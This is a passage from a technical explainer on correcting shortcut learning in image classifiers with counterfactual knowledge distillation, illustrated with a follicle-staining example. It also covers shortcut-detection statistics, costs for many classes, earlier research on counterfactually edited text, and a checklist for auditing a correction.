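| Typical size and stain | 5.5, right | 2.5, right |
| Unusual size | −0.5, wrong | 2.5, right |
| Unusual stain | 2.5, right | −0.5, wrong |
| Unusual size and stain | −3.5, wrong | −0.5, wrong |

The student gets two of the four kinds right before the correction and two afterwards. The weight on staining hasn't changed, but size no longer outweighs it when the stain is misleading. If the developer groups the test images only by size, and nearly all of them have the typical stain, AGA rises from about 50% to almost 100%. The repair looks perfect on that test, although the student now misclassifies follicles with an unusual stain more often.

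CFKD's first round wouldn't reveal the stain. The shortest route from a typical primordial follicle at (−1, −1, −1) to 80% confidence ends at c = −0.44, s = 0.69 and d = −0.16. Only size has changed sign, so CFKD adds a large follicle whose stain still matches its label. SCE's lock doesn't help, because with size fixed at −1, even a follicle with c = 1 and d = 1 has a logit of −0.5, which is too low to change the prediction.

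A second round could reveal the stain. The shortest route crosses the corrected student's boundary at c = −0.23 and d = 0.15, which is a false counterfactual. But if the search continues to 80% confidence, it ends at c = 0.20 and d = 0.79, where the rings have changed too, so CFKD discards the image and the second shortcut remains. A developer should therefore look at some counterfactuals from just past the boundary before deciding that no more rounds are necessary.

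Low accuracy in one group of images doesn't identify the cause by itself. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that a model may fail on a set of images because of one shortcut, several, or a lack of useful evidence in the images. Once someone suspects a particular feature, though, they can test it with little effort. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, screens each suspected cue on existing data before generating any counterfactuals. It takes examples in which the cue is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model predicts that wrong label more often than when the cue is absent.

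For the follicles, one would compare darkly stained primordial follicles with other primordial ones. Suppose the student calls 6 of 16 dark ones growing, but only 4 of 78 others. The test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

where p₁ and p₀ are the two error rates, p is the error rate in both sets together, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images. Here z is 3.8, far more than chance would normally produce. *UNMASK* runs this check on training data. Image classifiers that have memorised their training images need held-out images instead. A high z isn't proof of a shortcut, because darkly stained follicles may simply have rings that are harder to see. Changing the stain and nothing else would settle that.

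Besides running more rounds, developers could combine several classifiers. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes LLE, a method that addresses coexisting shortcuts with an ensemble of last-layer classifiers. Training last layers takes little compute, so LLE might work well with counterfactual images, but developers would first have to find the shortcuts.

### Many classes and long runs

Each counterfactual search targets one class, so altering N images towards every other one of K classes takes N(K − 1) searches. The colorectal tissue collection from the 2023 study has nine classes, of which Bender and colleagues used two. With 1,000 images from all nine classes, one attempt per target would produce 8,000 counterfactuals. At SCE's speed of 0.02 images per second, generating them would take over four and a half days on one graphics processor, and an expert who spent ten seconds on each would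 need 22 hours to annotate them.

Choosing one random target per image would keep the total at 1,000. But nine classes have 72 possible class-to-class changes, so each would get only about 14 images. Targeting the student's second most likely class would concentrate the effort on pairs that the student already treats as similar, and could miss a shortcut between two classes that it never confuses on its biased data. Delzer and Bender tested only two-class tasks, so the size of this problem in practice is unknown.

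Even with two classes, slow generation limits what developers can find out. SCE takes about 56 hours to generate four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. Trying 20 settings would take 46 days, so Delzer and Bender couldn't search systematically for a way out of the asymmetric Camelyon17 failure. Readers can often spot this limit in a results table, where the slow method has a single run and no measure of spread. DiDAE would need a little over three hours for the same 4,000 tissue images, so repeated runs become practical once a suitable decoder and dictionary exist.

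Before correcting a classifier, it makes sense to check how much the correction could gain. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested correction methods other than CFKD on test data in which the training correlation was reversed. On artificial images of handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial gain when at most 85% of the training images with the spurious feature belonged to the associated class. At 95%, most methods improved the AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, by roughly 5 to 10 points. On other data, correction can help even when the correlation is weaker. Only 75% of the large follicles are growing, yet CFKD raised the follicle classifier's AGA by at least 11 points in the published tests. If group labels exist, the uncorrected student's accuracy in each group is a better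 guide to the possible gain than the correlation.

### What hand-edited texts showed earlier

Before CFKD, researchers tried a related idea on text. They had people change a few words of an example so that its correct label changed, for instance by replacing "a gripping film" with "a dull film" in a review. The rest of the review then appears with both labels, so relying on an actor's name or the genre doesn't help a classifier. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) collected well-known sets of such edits from crowdworkers, and later studies compared them with alternatives.

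*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples to the original ones improved performance on data from other sources, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples worked just as well. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences in the training data. Training on the edits also made models less robust on some deliberately difficult examples.

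Narrow edits can do harm because they leave other good evidence unchanged. Suppose a negative review calls a film dull and adds "I left after an hour". An editor making it positive with as few changes as possible might replace "dull" and overlook the second remark. That remark now appears with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it, even though it is a good sign of a bad review. The edits also don't help with any misleading cue that happens to change along with the adjective.

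Looser edits seem to help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a machine to generate counterfactual film reviews without keeping the changes minimal. Training on these reviews gave better results than training on the crowdworkers' edits on most tests with data from other sources. Training on the crowdworkers' edits worked better on human-written counterfactuals, possibly because the training and test examples were so similar.

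How much of this applies to CFKD depends on which images it keeps. A false counterfactual retains its label and its causal features, so it can't teach the student to ignore good evidence as a narrow text edit can. True counterfactuals can cause this problem, and the 2023 version of CFKD kept them. For example, growing follicles differ from primordial ones in the shape of their granulosa cells as well as in the number of layers. If the explainer adds a second ring of flattened cells and the image gets the label "growing", the student learns that cell shape matters less than it does. This is a reason to discard true counterfactuals, though keeping them in later rounds has benefits.

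The same comparison with ordinary data applies to CFKD, but the outcome depends on the strength of the shortcut. If 98% of images follow the usual pattern, 700 new ones contain about 14 from the minority groups, while 700 false counterfactuals could nearly all belong to those groups. For the follicles, 700 new images would contain about 126 minority images, all of them real and obtained without an explainer. A laboratory with many unlabelled slides should therefore compare CFKD with labelling more of them. The text edits were also at a disadvantage because people made them without looking at any model's mistakes, whereas CFKD targets the errors of one student.

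*COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) used automatically generated pairs of images and captions to train models that match the two. Removing the pairs that people had labelled incorrectly made little difference, but CFKD is more exposed to such mistakes, especially in later rounds, when most counterfactuals are true. The study also cites earlier work where counterfactual examples lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, although its own examples raised that accuracy. In CFKD, a modest fall in accuracy on biased test data can be a good sign, as was the fall in validation accuracy on the faces with a brightness shift.

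### Checking someone else's correction

Four requests catch most of these failures:

1. Ask for the accuracy on real, held-out images with equal numbers in every group, and for the size of those groups. If a student gets 16 of 24 follicles right, its accuracy in that group is 67%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 47% and 82%.
2. Ask for WGA before and after the correction, preferably from several runs. AGA alone would have hidden the harm on asymmetric Camelyon17.
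3. Generate fresh counterfactuals for the corrected student with a different kind of explainer, and include some from just past the decision boundary. The explainer used for the correction may miss the same shortcut again, much as models trained on human edits did best on human edits.
4. Repeat the correction with a teacher that answers at random, using the same data. If 900 of 1,000 counterfactuals are false, a random teacher adds about 450 correctly labelled images and only 50 wrong ones, so the student may well improve. The expert's judgements have to beat that result, not just the uncorrected student.
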